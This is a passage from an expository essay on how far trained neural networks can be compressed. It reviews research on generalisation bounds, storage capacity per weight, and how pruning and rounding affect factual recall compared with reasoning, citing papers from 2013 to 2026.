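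*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme result of this kind. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7.6 billion weights, to solve school mathematics problems by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The adapted model answered 91% of the test problems correctly. The paper gives the accuracy before training as 76% in its text and 88.2% in a table, so the gain was either 15 percentage points or less than four. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% when every weight was trained.

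This worked with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve a problem and learns only whether its answer was right. When the model learned from worked answers instead, 13 numbers brought it to only 83%. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model store many irrelevant details of the answers, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. With 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes, the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. They also note that Qwen may have met similar problems in its original training. If so, the 26 bytes may have brought out a skill the model already had, and nobody has shown that a skill learned from scratch would fit in so little space.

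### What a generalisation bound certifies

A generalisation bound is a guarantee about how well a network will do on data beyond its training examples. Few networks have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them would fit a great deal of data by luck. Suppose a network compresses to C bits, the training set has m independent examples, and the loss on any example lies within a range of width Δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

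expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

The guarantee gets weaker as the compressed network gets larger, and stronger as the number of examples grows. For the models below, guessing the next token at random gives a loss of about 15 bits, so a bound above that level guarantees nothing.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first useful bounds on language models' loss on new text. For an ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the bound was 70.76 bits per token, worse than the 15.62 bits for random guessing. They then trained GPT-2 within a small subspace, using at most 200,000 numbers, each rounded to one of at most 17 values. The part of the network that depended on the data then took up at most about 100 kilobytes, and the bound fell to 12.12 bits. But the compressed model often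 wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on new text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model.

A later version treats each token as an example, instead of each document, which makes m much larger and allows larger files. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, applied it to LLaMA2, a family of open models from Meta that others had rounded to 2 bits per weight. The bounds are for a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, and the sizes count 2 bits for every weight:

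| Model | Approximate size | Guaranteed loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 1.8 GB | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 3.3 GB | 4.52 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 17.5 GB | 6.14 |
| Guessing | – | 14.97 |

The largest model predicts text best but has the weakest guarantee, because the square-root term grows with the number of weights. Mixing 10% random guessing into the predictions limits how badly they can fail and makes Δ about 18 bits. By a rough calculation, that term then adds about 1.2 bits to the bound on the loss for 7 billion weights and 3.6 bits for 70 billion.

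These bounds cover models of up to 70 billion weights. The largest is stored in a 17.5-gigabyte file, which is small enough, compared with the amount of text, to rule out luck as the explanation for its performance. The bounds don't imply that predicting the text requires a file that large. They also apply only to a fairly narrow kind of new data, in which the preceding text comes from the collection and only the next token is newly sampled.

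Simple word statistics can't explain the results. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues computed the same bound for tables that predict each token from the few tokens before it. The best table used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits, while tables that used four were so large that their bound was 22.4 bits. A rounded GPT-2 had a bound of 7.9 bits with four preceding tokens and 7.6 bits with its full context, so it must represent longer patterns far more compactly than a table does.

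Requential coding, which Finzi and colleagues used to measure structural information, improves on these figures because the code's length depends on how much the network learned, not on how many weights it has. Qiu and colleagues report that it gives stronger guarantees for models with billions of weights than heavy rounding could, even if rounding did no damage. They also found that, among models with the same loss, those with more weights had much shorter codes. A network with more weights can therefore contain less information, so the growth of language models is poor evidence that the information in them has grown as fast.

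*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends such bounds to models that learn to reason, using the tiny updates that Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced. Like the 13 numbers, these bounds measure what the later training adds to an already trained model.

### How many bits a weight can store

Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on random strings, which it can only memorise. The amount it has stored is the number of bits in the strings minus the number needed to encode them using the trained network's predictions. Researchers add strings until this amount stops growing, then divide it by the number of weights to get the network's capacity in bits per weight.

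Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies and found that models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. All three figures are well below the 16 bits usually used for each weight, which helps explain why rounding weights to 4 bits does so little harm.

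Other set-ups give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per weight in an adapter attached to a Qwen model, and calls this a lower limit because longer training might have stored more. With some smaller models, the measured value was zero for the largest set of strings, because the adapter had learned the strings' general statistics but hadn't yet memorised any single string well enough to count. These figures measure how much a particular kind of training stores, and better training might store more.

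At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes, while its file at 16 bits per weight takes up 16 gigabytes. More than three-quarters of the file is therefore surplus even when the model is full. It is harder to say whether language models are full. Finzi and colleagues' formula gave an estimate of 11 gigabytes of structural information in a trillion tokens of text, which would take about 24 billion weights to store at 3.6 bits each, or 44 billion at 2 bits. That estimate may be several times too high, and a capacity for random strings may not apply to other kinds of information. Still, the comparison suggests that a model with a few billion weights, trained on trillions of tokens, may not have much spare room.

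### Whether the slack is shrinking

If training on more text stores more information in the weights, rounding them should do more damage. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that the harm from rounding did grow with the amount of training data in models of every size it tested, though it was smaller in larger models trained on the same amount. The harm also grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. Beyond a certain point, more training makes the rounded model worse, because the added harm from rounding exceeds the improvement from training.

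The paper suggests that longer training puts more information into the weights. That is plausible, but sensitivity to rounding isn't a direct measure of information. A change in the distribution of the weights could also make them more sensitive, in which case a better rounding method might avoid the damage.

The main evidence that trained networks are still much larger than the data require is that the models reaching a given score on standard tests keep getting smaller. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of weights a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 4 billion weights that performs as well as a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3. The paper proposes that the highest density grows exponentially, and later work estimates that it doubles about every 3.5 months.

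*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) illustrates the trend with a 2026 model of 7 billion weights that matches a 2023 model of 70 billion. But a tenfold reduction in three years means that the required size halved about every 11 months. If it had halved every 3.5 months, a model with fewer than 60 million weights would now match the 2023 model. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain. Test scores may also rise because developers train their models on similar questions, and the densing paper acknowledges that nobody can measure a model's absolute ability accurately.

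Models with fewer weights don't always store proportionally less information. Small recent models usually train on much more text per weight than older ones did. If an older model stored half a bit per weight and a newer one with a tenth as many weights stores two bits per weight, the total number of bits falls only 2.5-fold. This would reconcile the densing law with the results on rounding, since each remaining weight would store more information.

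Bojie Li tested whether newer models also store more facts per weight. Li used 1,400 questions on topics such as the founding years of institutions and the work of little-known researchers, chosen so that nobody could derive the answers from general knowledge. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of size. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Li measured a monthly rise of 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

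This is fair evidence that the slack is smaller for obscure facts than for the skills that standard tests measure. But Bojie Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which accounts for part of the neat relation with size. The work also comes from a single author at a company, and other researchers would need to repeat it.

These questions also provide one of the few measurements of models from 2026. They need only a model's answers, so Bojie Li could apply them to models with unpublished weights, but the size estimates can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Pruning, rounding and coding all require the weights, which most leading companies don't publish. The bounds for LLaMA2 concern models from 2023, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured capacity in models no larger than 1.5 billion weights. Estimates of the slack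 in the largest current models therefore rely mostly on extrapolation.

### Simple rules that training misses

Some studies start from data with a known simple rule and look at whether the network uses it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) compared two ways of making networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and outputs the colour of that point. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained networks of the same design, in the usual way, to draw the same pictures.

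The pictures looked almost identical, but the networks worked differently. In the bred skull network, the intermediate values formed orderly, symmetrical patterns, and changing a single weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, the values formed irregular patches, and changing a weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unrelated pieces, and entangled, because it mixes separate features.

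This is strong evidence that ordinary training can miss a simple organisation that the same network design can have. It is weaker evidence about large models, because each network learned only one picture and did not have to generalise to new ones. As with Wolfram's arrays, the task did not reward a simple solution.

The task in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) did require predicting new cases. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to give the force on a planet, and searched for a short formula that matched its outputs. The formulas they found looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned rules of thumb for its task rather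 than the law behind the data.

The network may still have learned a different simple rule, perhaps one close to the geometry of orbits that people knew before Newton. Each planet in such a simulation follows an ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipse and the planet's speed along it can predict its position without calculating a force. The study shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee that a network has found the shortest law, but it doesn't measure how long the network's own method is.

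In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. They then looked for the smallest part of each network, or circuit, that could do a simple task, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks was small enough to explain connection by connection.

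So part of the tangle in an ordinary network comes from how it was trained, since a network trained differently can predict equally well with much smaller circuits. But these sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser made predictions worse. Larger networks eased this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The tasks they explained follow short rules, so these small circuits don't show how a network stores arbitrary facts.

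### Why these results set only upper limits

Compressing a network proves that the task needs no more than the compressed size, but a failed attempt proves nothing about the task, because another method may succeed. For the same set of handwritten digits, the smallest known description shrank from hundreds of kilobytes to 3 kilobytes when Li and colleagues restricted training to a subspace. The code that Blier and Ollivier used was shorter still, at about half a kilobyte given the images.

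Proving a lower limit on the size the data require means ruling out every shorter description, including ones nobody has thought of. This is possible for the 50,000 shuffled labels, which are random and so almost certainly need about 166,000 bits, but not for natural text.

Bojie Li's questions come closest to setting a lower limit on the size of a network trained on natural data. Someone who can narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities still needs about 9 bits to store the right one. A model that knows many such years must hold at least that many bits for each, unless some unnoticed rule connects them. But at 9 bits each, the answers to all 1,400 questions would fit in 1.6 kilobytes. Bojie Li converts bits into a minimum number of weights by dividing by the number of bits that current models store per weight, which better training could increase.

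Showing that a model has a larger minimum size would require testing it on a random sample from a very long list of facts. If it correctly answered 30% of the questions sampled from a list of a billion facts, and couldn't have guessed the answers, it would have to store about 2.7 billion bits, or 340 megabytes.

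## Which capabilities compress well and which do not

The results from Bojie Li's questions suggested that small models are catching up with large ones on standard tests but not on obscure facts. A network may therefore need much more space for some abilities than for others, so no single answer about its compressibility would be right. The most detailed estimate of such a difference comes from a study of people.

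### Words take up more space than grammar

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits of information about English a speaker has learned by adulthood. They measured knowledge by how much it reduces uncertainty, so someone who learns which of eight equally likely options is right gains three bits.

| Kind of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
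|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 554,000 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,000 | 12.5 million | 40.8 million |

Word meanings make up 96% of the best guess. Syntax, the way words combine into sentences, takes up fewer bits than three word meanings.

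For sounds, Mollica and Piantadosi compared the full range that people can hear with the narrow range that identifies a particular sound. One consonant cue is the delay before the vocal cords start to vibrate, which distinguishes "p" from "b". Each consonant cue they examined required 3 to 5 bits, while the frequencies that identify a vowel required 15 bits. They assumed that a consonant needs three cues of 5 bits each, so they allowed 15 bits for each of 50 sounds.

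They assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms. They estimated the information in a word's form by calculating how surprising its sequence of sounds would be to someone who knew which sounds tend to follow each other. The average was 43 bits per word when they predicted each sound from its frequency alone, and 16 bits when they predicted it from the three sounds before it. The estimate was still falling as they included more of the preceding sounds, so they settled on 10 bits.

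One estimate for word meanings assumes a space with 300 dimensions in which each word covers a small region. Distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of word meanings, suggested about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word. The low estimate assumes instead that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word matches each one, which takes about 14 bits per word.

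For frequencies, 251 people judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi inferred that people distinguish about four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word. For syntax, they counted the ways to group the words of a sentence into nested pairs. Three words allow two groupings, or one bit, and 11 words allow 16,796, or 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to have different structures.

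The figure for meanings is the roughest, and it may be too low even on the paper's own assumptions, because the formula appears to omit a factor of two. Including it would raise the best guess to 24 million bits. The figure for syntax covers only the grouping of words, and a program that could parse new sentences would need more than 697 bits. The 1,700-page grammar that Halevy and colleagues mentioned is far longer, though much of a grammar book consists of examples and facts about particular words. The estimate also leaves out intonation and knowledge of how people use language in conversation. Even so, the gap between words and syntax is so large that errors of this kind are unlikely to reverse it.

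### Recall fails before reading does

A language model may show a similar contrast between the facts it has stored and its ability to use a text it is given. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested this by pruning four language models with 13 to 33 billion weights. They recorded the largest share of weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

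| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, from memory | 30% |
| Questions about entries in a database, from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a passage containing the answer | 50% |
| Questions from Google searches, with such a passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that gives a made-up answer | 70% |
| Classifying lists of numbers by a rule shown in 32 examples | 60–70% |

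The made-up answers provide the best evidence. If a passage names the wrong author of a novel, for example, a model that repeats that name must have taken it from the passage. Several models even improved slightly after pruning.

Jin and colleagues found the same pattern without pruning, in models of different sizes trained on the same amount of text. A model with 13 billion weights answered over 5% fewer questions from memory than one with 30 billion. When the prompt contained the answer, a model with only 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of the largest.

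The gap was smaller in two further tests. With another pruning method, the limits were 30% for trivia from memory, 40% for trivia with a passage and 50% for the number lists. In two versions of another model, the limits for the same tasks were 20%, 30% and 50%.

The results for the number lists are also less reliable than they look, because guessing between two classes is right half the time. If a model's accuracy falls from 55% to 52.3%, it loses only 5% in relative terms but more than half of its advantage over guessing. Jin and colleagues made the lists longer to check that the task wasn't too easy, and found that models then tolerated 80% pruning instead of 60%. Models should not tolerate more pruning on a harder task. They likely appeared to because their accuracy started closer to 50% and had less room to fall. Questions with made-up answers avoid this problem because a model could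 almost never guess the answer.

Jin and colleagues suggest that storing independent facts takes more space as their number grows, while learning from examples may need only a small general mechanism. Similarly, a table of unrelated facts grows with each entry, but the program that looks up an entry can stay short.

### Separating shared weights from specialised ones

Pruning removes weights without regard to what they do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the parts of a network that store memorised text. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

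A small change to the weights that ruins only a model's recitation of one poem sharply raises the loss on that poem, but barely affects the average loss over millions of passages. A small change that makes every sentence slightly harder to predict raises that average more. Directions in weight space with high average curvature should therefore be ones that many inputs share, and memorised passages should depend more on directions with low average curvature.

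Merullo and colleagues applied this idea to OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the numbers entering each weight matrix, as well as how sensitive the loss was to the numbers coming out.
2. They used the main patterns in these two sets of records to split each matrix into components, and estimated the curvature of each one.
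3. In three of the 32 layers, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, then set the others to zero.

The edited model recited 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, at a cost of about 0.26 bits per token. Its other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

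| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Common facts also survived compression better than rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. This fits the idea that common facts depend on directions that many inputs share, while rare facts depend on directions that few other inputs use.

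The method separated the two kinds of knowledge most cleanly in an image network trained on ImageNet with random labels for a tenth of the pictures. After the edit, the network repeated the random label for 3.5% of those pictures, down from 82%, and gave the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. So a network can contain both a general procedure and arbitrary exceptions that researchers can largely remove without damaging the procedure, as Lillicrap and Kording's division between principles and data would require.

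### Arithmetic behaves like recall

The result for mathematics does not fit a simple division between facts and reasoning, because the edited model can keep the plan for solving a problem and lose the ability to do the addition. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260.

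Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many small sums, or that it may use a precise method that depends on directions few other tasks need. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark found would be an example of such a method. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

Either way, the share of accuracy that survives an edit does not measure how compressible an ability is. A few lines of code can add any two numbers, so addition has a far shorter description than a long list of chief executives, yet the edit damaged addition at least as much as recall. The surviving accuracy reflects how widely the network shares the weights behind an ability, and even a short method can depend on weights that the network uses for nothing else.

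The high scores for logic also need careful interpretation, because with only two possible answers, a score can rise without any improvement in reasoning. In one example of an improvement, the original model evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as "True", while the edited model correctly answered "False". But both versions wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true. The edited model reached the right answer only because it joined this result to the last "False" with "and" instead of "or".

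### Compressing models that reason at length

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer, which makes them a harder test for compression. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, studied DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and smaller models trained to imitate it. They tested mathematics with problems from the AIME competition, formal logic with FOLIO, and reasoning about schedules with Temporal Sequences. MuSiQue asks questions that require several facts, which the models had to recall from memory. For a 70-billion-weight imitator, pruning had these effects:

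| Weights removed | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100.0% | 13.0% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% | 14.0% |
| 40% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% |

With 40% of its weights pruned, the model lost more than half of its score on MuSiQue but only a tenth on AIME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. But the scores also collapse in order of test difficulty, with MuSiQue, the hardest, first, then AIME, then the two easy tests. If the recall questions had been as easy as those about schedules, the model's score on them might have held up under just as much pruning.

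Another comparison has a similar weakness. A 32-billion-weight imitator based on Qwen matched the 70-billion-weight model on the three reasoning tests, averaging 82.2% compared with 81.8%, but scored only 2.7% on MuSiQue, compared with 13.3%. These results fit the idea that knowledge needs more weights than reasoning does, but the two models also come from different families and learned from different text.

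Rounding the weights did less damage than pruning them. The full DeepSeek-R1, rounded to an average of about 2.5 bits per weight, did as well as the original on the three reasoning tests and got the same number of MuSiQue questions exactly right. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend rounding for tasks that need a lot of knowledge, because it keeps every weight. This advice has limits, since in their own tests, rounding the 70-billion-weight model to 3 bits with two different methods lowered its MuSiQue score by 57–65%, compared with 17–29% for its AIME score.

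*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2025) also found that rounding to 4 bits does little harm to most reasoning models but that rounding to 3 bits is risky. Models lost up to four times as much accuracy on competition problems as on primary-school ones. Small errors have more chances to matter in a long solution than in recalling a date, which a model needs to get right only once. If each of 1,000 steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error that ruins the solution, only 37% of solutions will avoid one.

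A model can score lower after rounding even when it still finds the right answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of the failures it examined, the rounded model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Rounding had the largest effect on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of argument. Some of the abandoned answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that rounding can damage a model's ability to stop at the right point while leaving much of its mathematical ability intact.

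The order can reverse when engineers compress something other than the weights. A model keeps intermediate results for all the text so far in a working memory called the cache. *Semantic Integrity Matters* (2025) reports that when this cache was heavily compressed in a model with eight billion weights, the model could still find information in long documents fairly well but became much worse at mathematics problems that followed many worked examples. The reversal may occur because reasoning needs few weights but a lot of working memory.

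### Very small networks that solve puzzles

If reasoning needs little stored information, a very small network should be able to do some of it. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a network with seven million weights and two layers that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of Chollet's puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. Most of the large language models available at the time did worse, although they had more than 10,000 times as many weights.

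The network makes up for its size by running many times on the same puzzle. It keeps two lists of numbers, z_L and z_H, and updates them with the same function f, where x is the puzzle:

z_L ← f(z_L, z_H + x), repeated several times, then z_H ← f(z_H, z_L).

It then repeats the whole cycle. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), an earlier design with 27 million weights used two separate networks for these updates and scored 40.3%. The smaller design scored higher with about a quarter of the weights. The looped model that Finzi and colleagues trained on rule 54 also replaced stored knowledge with more computation steps.

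The small network's seven million weights take up 28 megabytes at 32 bits each, which proves that some difficult puzzles can be solved with no more than that. It doesn't show that a language model's reasoning would fit in the same space. The small network trains on puzzles, and the grids contain everything it needs to know about a new one. A language model has to understand a question in words and work out which facts are relevant before it can start, and most of its weights may serve purposes that the puzzles don't test.

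### A small core that looks facts up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion weights that gives up most encyclopaedic knowledge for general ability. In an interview that the company Solenya quotes on its blog, he says that in 20 years a model with a billion weights may hold a productive conversation and look up facts when it needs them, because "it knows that it doesn't know". *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post from a few weeks before Karpathy's proposal, predicts similar models that would get most of their knowledge through tools.

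The results of Jin and colleagues support this idea, since pruned models could still use a passage they were given after they had begun to lose facts. Cost is another argument for it. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that adding a short summary from a search is far cheaper than running a model large enough to store the facts.

Goedecke also gives the main objection, that reasoning may itself require a lot of background knowledge. Suppose a patient has muscle pain, takes a drug for high cholesterol and drinks grapefruit juice every morning. Grapefruit can increase the effect of some of these drugs enough to cause muscle pain. A model that has never learned this can look it up, but only if it first identifies the drug or the juice as a possible cause. The experiments with passages don't test this step, because the researchers had already chosen the right passage.

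A defender of the core can reply that the model doesn't need to store the fact about grapefruit. If it has learned that drugs have side effects and can interact with food, it will search for the drug and probably find the warning. This general knowledge takes up much less space than a list of every interaction. It is therefore safer to leave out a fact the model would need only as an answer, such as a founding year, than one it would use to decide what to search for.

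At 3.6 bits per weight, a core of three billion weights could store roughly 1.35 gigabytes. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a language takes 1.5 megabytes, about a thousandth of that. Knowledge about the world could take up far more. Lillicrap and Kording's 30,000 kinds of object would fill the core at 45 kilobytes each, leaving no room for other knowledge. At a megabyte each, they would need about 67 billion weights. Whether a small core is possible therefore depends partly on how much information each kind of object requires, which nobody has measured well.

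The training text may also make models harder to compress. In a 2024 comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's website, Karpathy wrote that examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the text that models learn from. Training a model to predict the next word of an essay about a war rewards it for both following the argument and remembering the dates. He expected models to grow before they could shrink, because large models would first have to rewrite the training text in a better form. If he is right, the difficulty of removing facts from current models is weak evidence that it would be hard in models trained on the rewritten text.

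A model that can look things up still needs to do its own reasoning. *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes models with seven and eight billion weights that wrote shortened working and were given stored examples of reasoning. The examples often helped most when the working was shortest on primary-school problems, and when it was of medium length on harder ones. The paper suggests that a model with too little working can no longer interpret and apply what it retrieves.

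I think the evidence supports moving obscure facts out of a network, but it doesn't yet show that reasoning in open domains can work without a large store of general knowledge.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of how compression affects recall and reasoning would use two sets of questions that the original model answers with equal accuracy and similar confidence. Confidence matters because small changes to the weights will first affect answers that scored only slightly higher than the alternatives. The sets should also match in the chance of guessing correctly and the length of the working. Otherwise the test may show only that compression hurts performance on hard questions or long answers.

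Researchers would also need to measure size in bits, because the share of weights removed is a poor guide to how much information a skill needs. By the earlier calculation, removing half the weights of a model that uses 16 bits for each leaves about 9 bits per original weight. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 70-billion-weight model scored 23–27% on AIME after such pruning. With all its weights rounded to 3 bits, it scored 47–54%, roughly twice as high with a file about a third of the size. A better measure would be the size of the smallest file that still lets a network perform the skill after further training, within a fixed running time.

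Bits also measure the damage from compression better than benchmark scores do. If a network's probability for the right answer falls from 90% to 45%, encoding that answer takes exactly one more bit. The same change may lower a benchmark score by a full mark or not at all, depending on whether another answer is now more likely than the right one.

The reasoning problems should also differ from anything in the training data. The 2024 AIME problems were public before DeepSeek-R1 appeared in 2025, so some of the solutions may have come partly from recall. Jin and colleagues avoided this by generating new classification rules, and one of the logic tests used by Merullo and colleagues gives the rules of an invented language in the prompt. Tests should also include larger numbers and longer problems than those in the training data. The sine-curve network of Hasson and colleagues, for example, failed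 only outside its training range.

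## Whether a short description can leave the detail out

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules. Nobody could list where they all are, yet pressure and temperature predict much of the air's behaviour. Warming a sealed bottle of air from 20 °C to 50 °C raises the pressure by about 10%, whatever the individual molecules are doing. A trained network might have a similar summary even if no short program reproduces all its outputs. Such a summary would be lossy, meaning that it leaves out detail and reproduces the network's behaviour only approximately.

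Lillicrap and Kording discuss the analogy with a gas because many neuroscientists hope to summarize the brain in the same way, but they reject it for complicated skills. The molecules of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a lossy model of eye movements might be useful. But they think no compact model can work where the environment itself has no compact description.

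Both differences also apply to trained networks. Unlike two oxygen molecules, two weights usually can't be swapped without changing the output. Training is also supposed to leave a lasting record, whereas collisions quickly erase a molecule's history. The objection is therefore serious, but some systems made of unlike parts do have short summaries.

### Models in which few combinations matter

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies how strongly a model's predictions depend on each of its parameters. One example is a particle that hops along a row of sites. At each step it stays put or moves up to three sites left or right, and seven parameters set the probabilities of these options.

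Suppose the particle is equally likely to move left or right. Under one rule, it moves one site at every step. Under another, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves two sites. After one step the rules are easy to tell apart, because only the second can leave the particle where it started. After 100 steps, the particle has about a 73% chance of being within ten sites of its starting point under either rule. The average move and the spread of the moves are now enough to predict almost everything. Physicists use the same two quantities, called drift and diffusion, to describe a spreading drop of ink.

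To measure this, Machta and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix,

g_μν = −Σ_x P(x) ∂² log P(x) / ∂θ_μ ∂θ_ν,

where P(x) is the probability of observing x and the θs are the parameters. Each eigenvector of the matrix is a combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the observations depend on that combination. If one eigenvalue is 10^10 times smaller than another, its combination takes 10^10 times as much data to measure and matters 10^5 times less to the system's behaviour. After one hop, all seven eigenvalues are equal. After several hops, they differ by many orders of magnitude.

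The example of the hopping particle doesn't fully answer Lillicrap and Kording's argument, because the same rule applies at every site, which makes the sites interchangeable. Machta and colleagues also include two models whose parts differ, one of chemical signalling in cells and one a neural network. These are a better answer, since their eigenvalues also fall off steeply. But such models often lack the clear gap between small and large scales that physicists rely on to derive a simpler theory. A researcher may therefore know that few combinations of weights matter and still have no simple model to replace the network.

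*Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression and distinguishes it from state-space compression, in which a coarse-grained description of a system's states predicts its future. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-graining of cellular automata fits the definition of state-space compression.

How many combinations matter also depends on what the researcher measures. Machta and colleagues expect no steep fall in the eigenvalues if an experiment measures one parameter at a time. A language model's average loss is a collective measurement, like the spread of many particles, while asking it to name one company's chief executive is closer to measuring a single parameter. When Merullo and colleagues removed components that mattered little to a language model's average loss, the model could no longer reproduce most of the passages it had memorised. A summary that keeps whatever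 matters most on average is therefore likely to lose rare facts first.

### Summaries that hold at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the broader natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the information about a system that matters far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than the system. Someone catching a ball needs to know its position, speed and spin, but nothing about the separate motions of its atoms. If this is generally true, people and networks should arrive at similar summaries, and a person could describe a network's knowledge in familiar concepts.

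Comparisons between trained networks test part of this claim. Yuan and Søgaard studied seven Othello models and found that all of them represented the board in similar ways, as the hypothesis predicts, although all seven learned the same game. Networks trained on modular addition were less alike. Among those that placed the numbers on circles, some added angles and others took midpoints. So the evidence is better for shared concepts than for shared methods, and an account of how a network works has to describe both.

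The hypothesis also allows a summary to be long when details are preserved over distance. Collisions blur the motions of molecules, but people copy text exactly, so a telephone number or the colour of the balloons in a song can reach another continent unchanged. Each of these facts is small, but a language model has to predict text that contains an enormous number of them.

### What a power law leaves out

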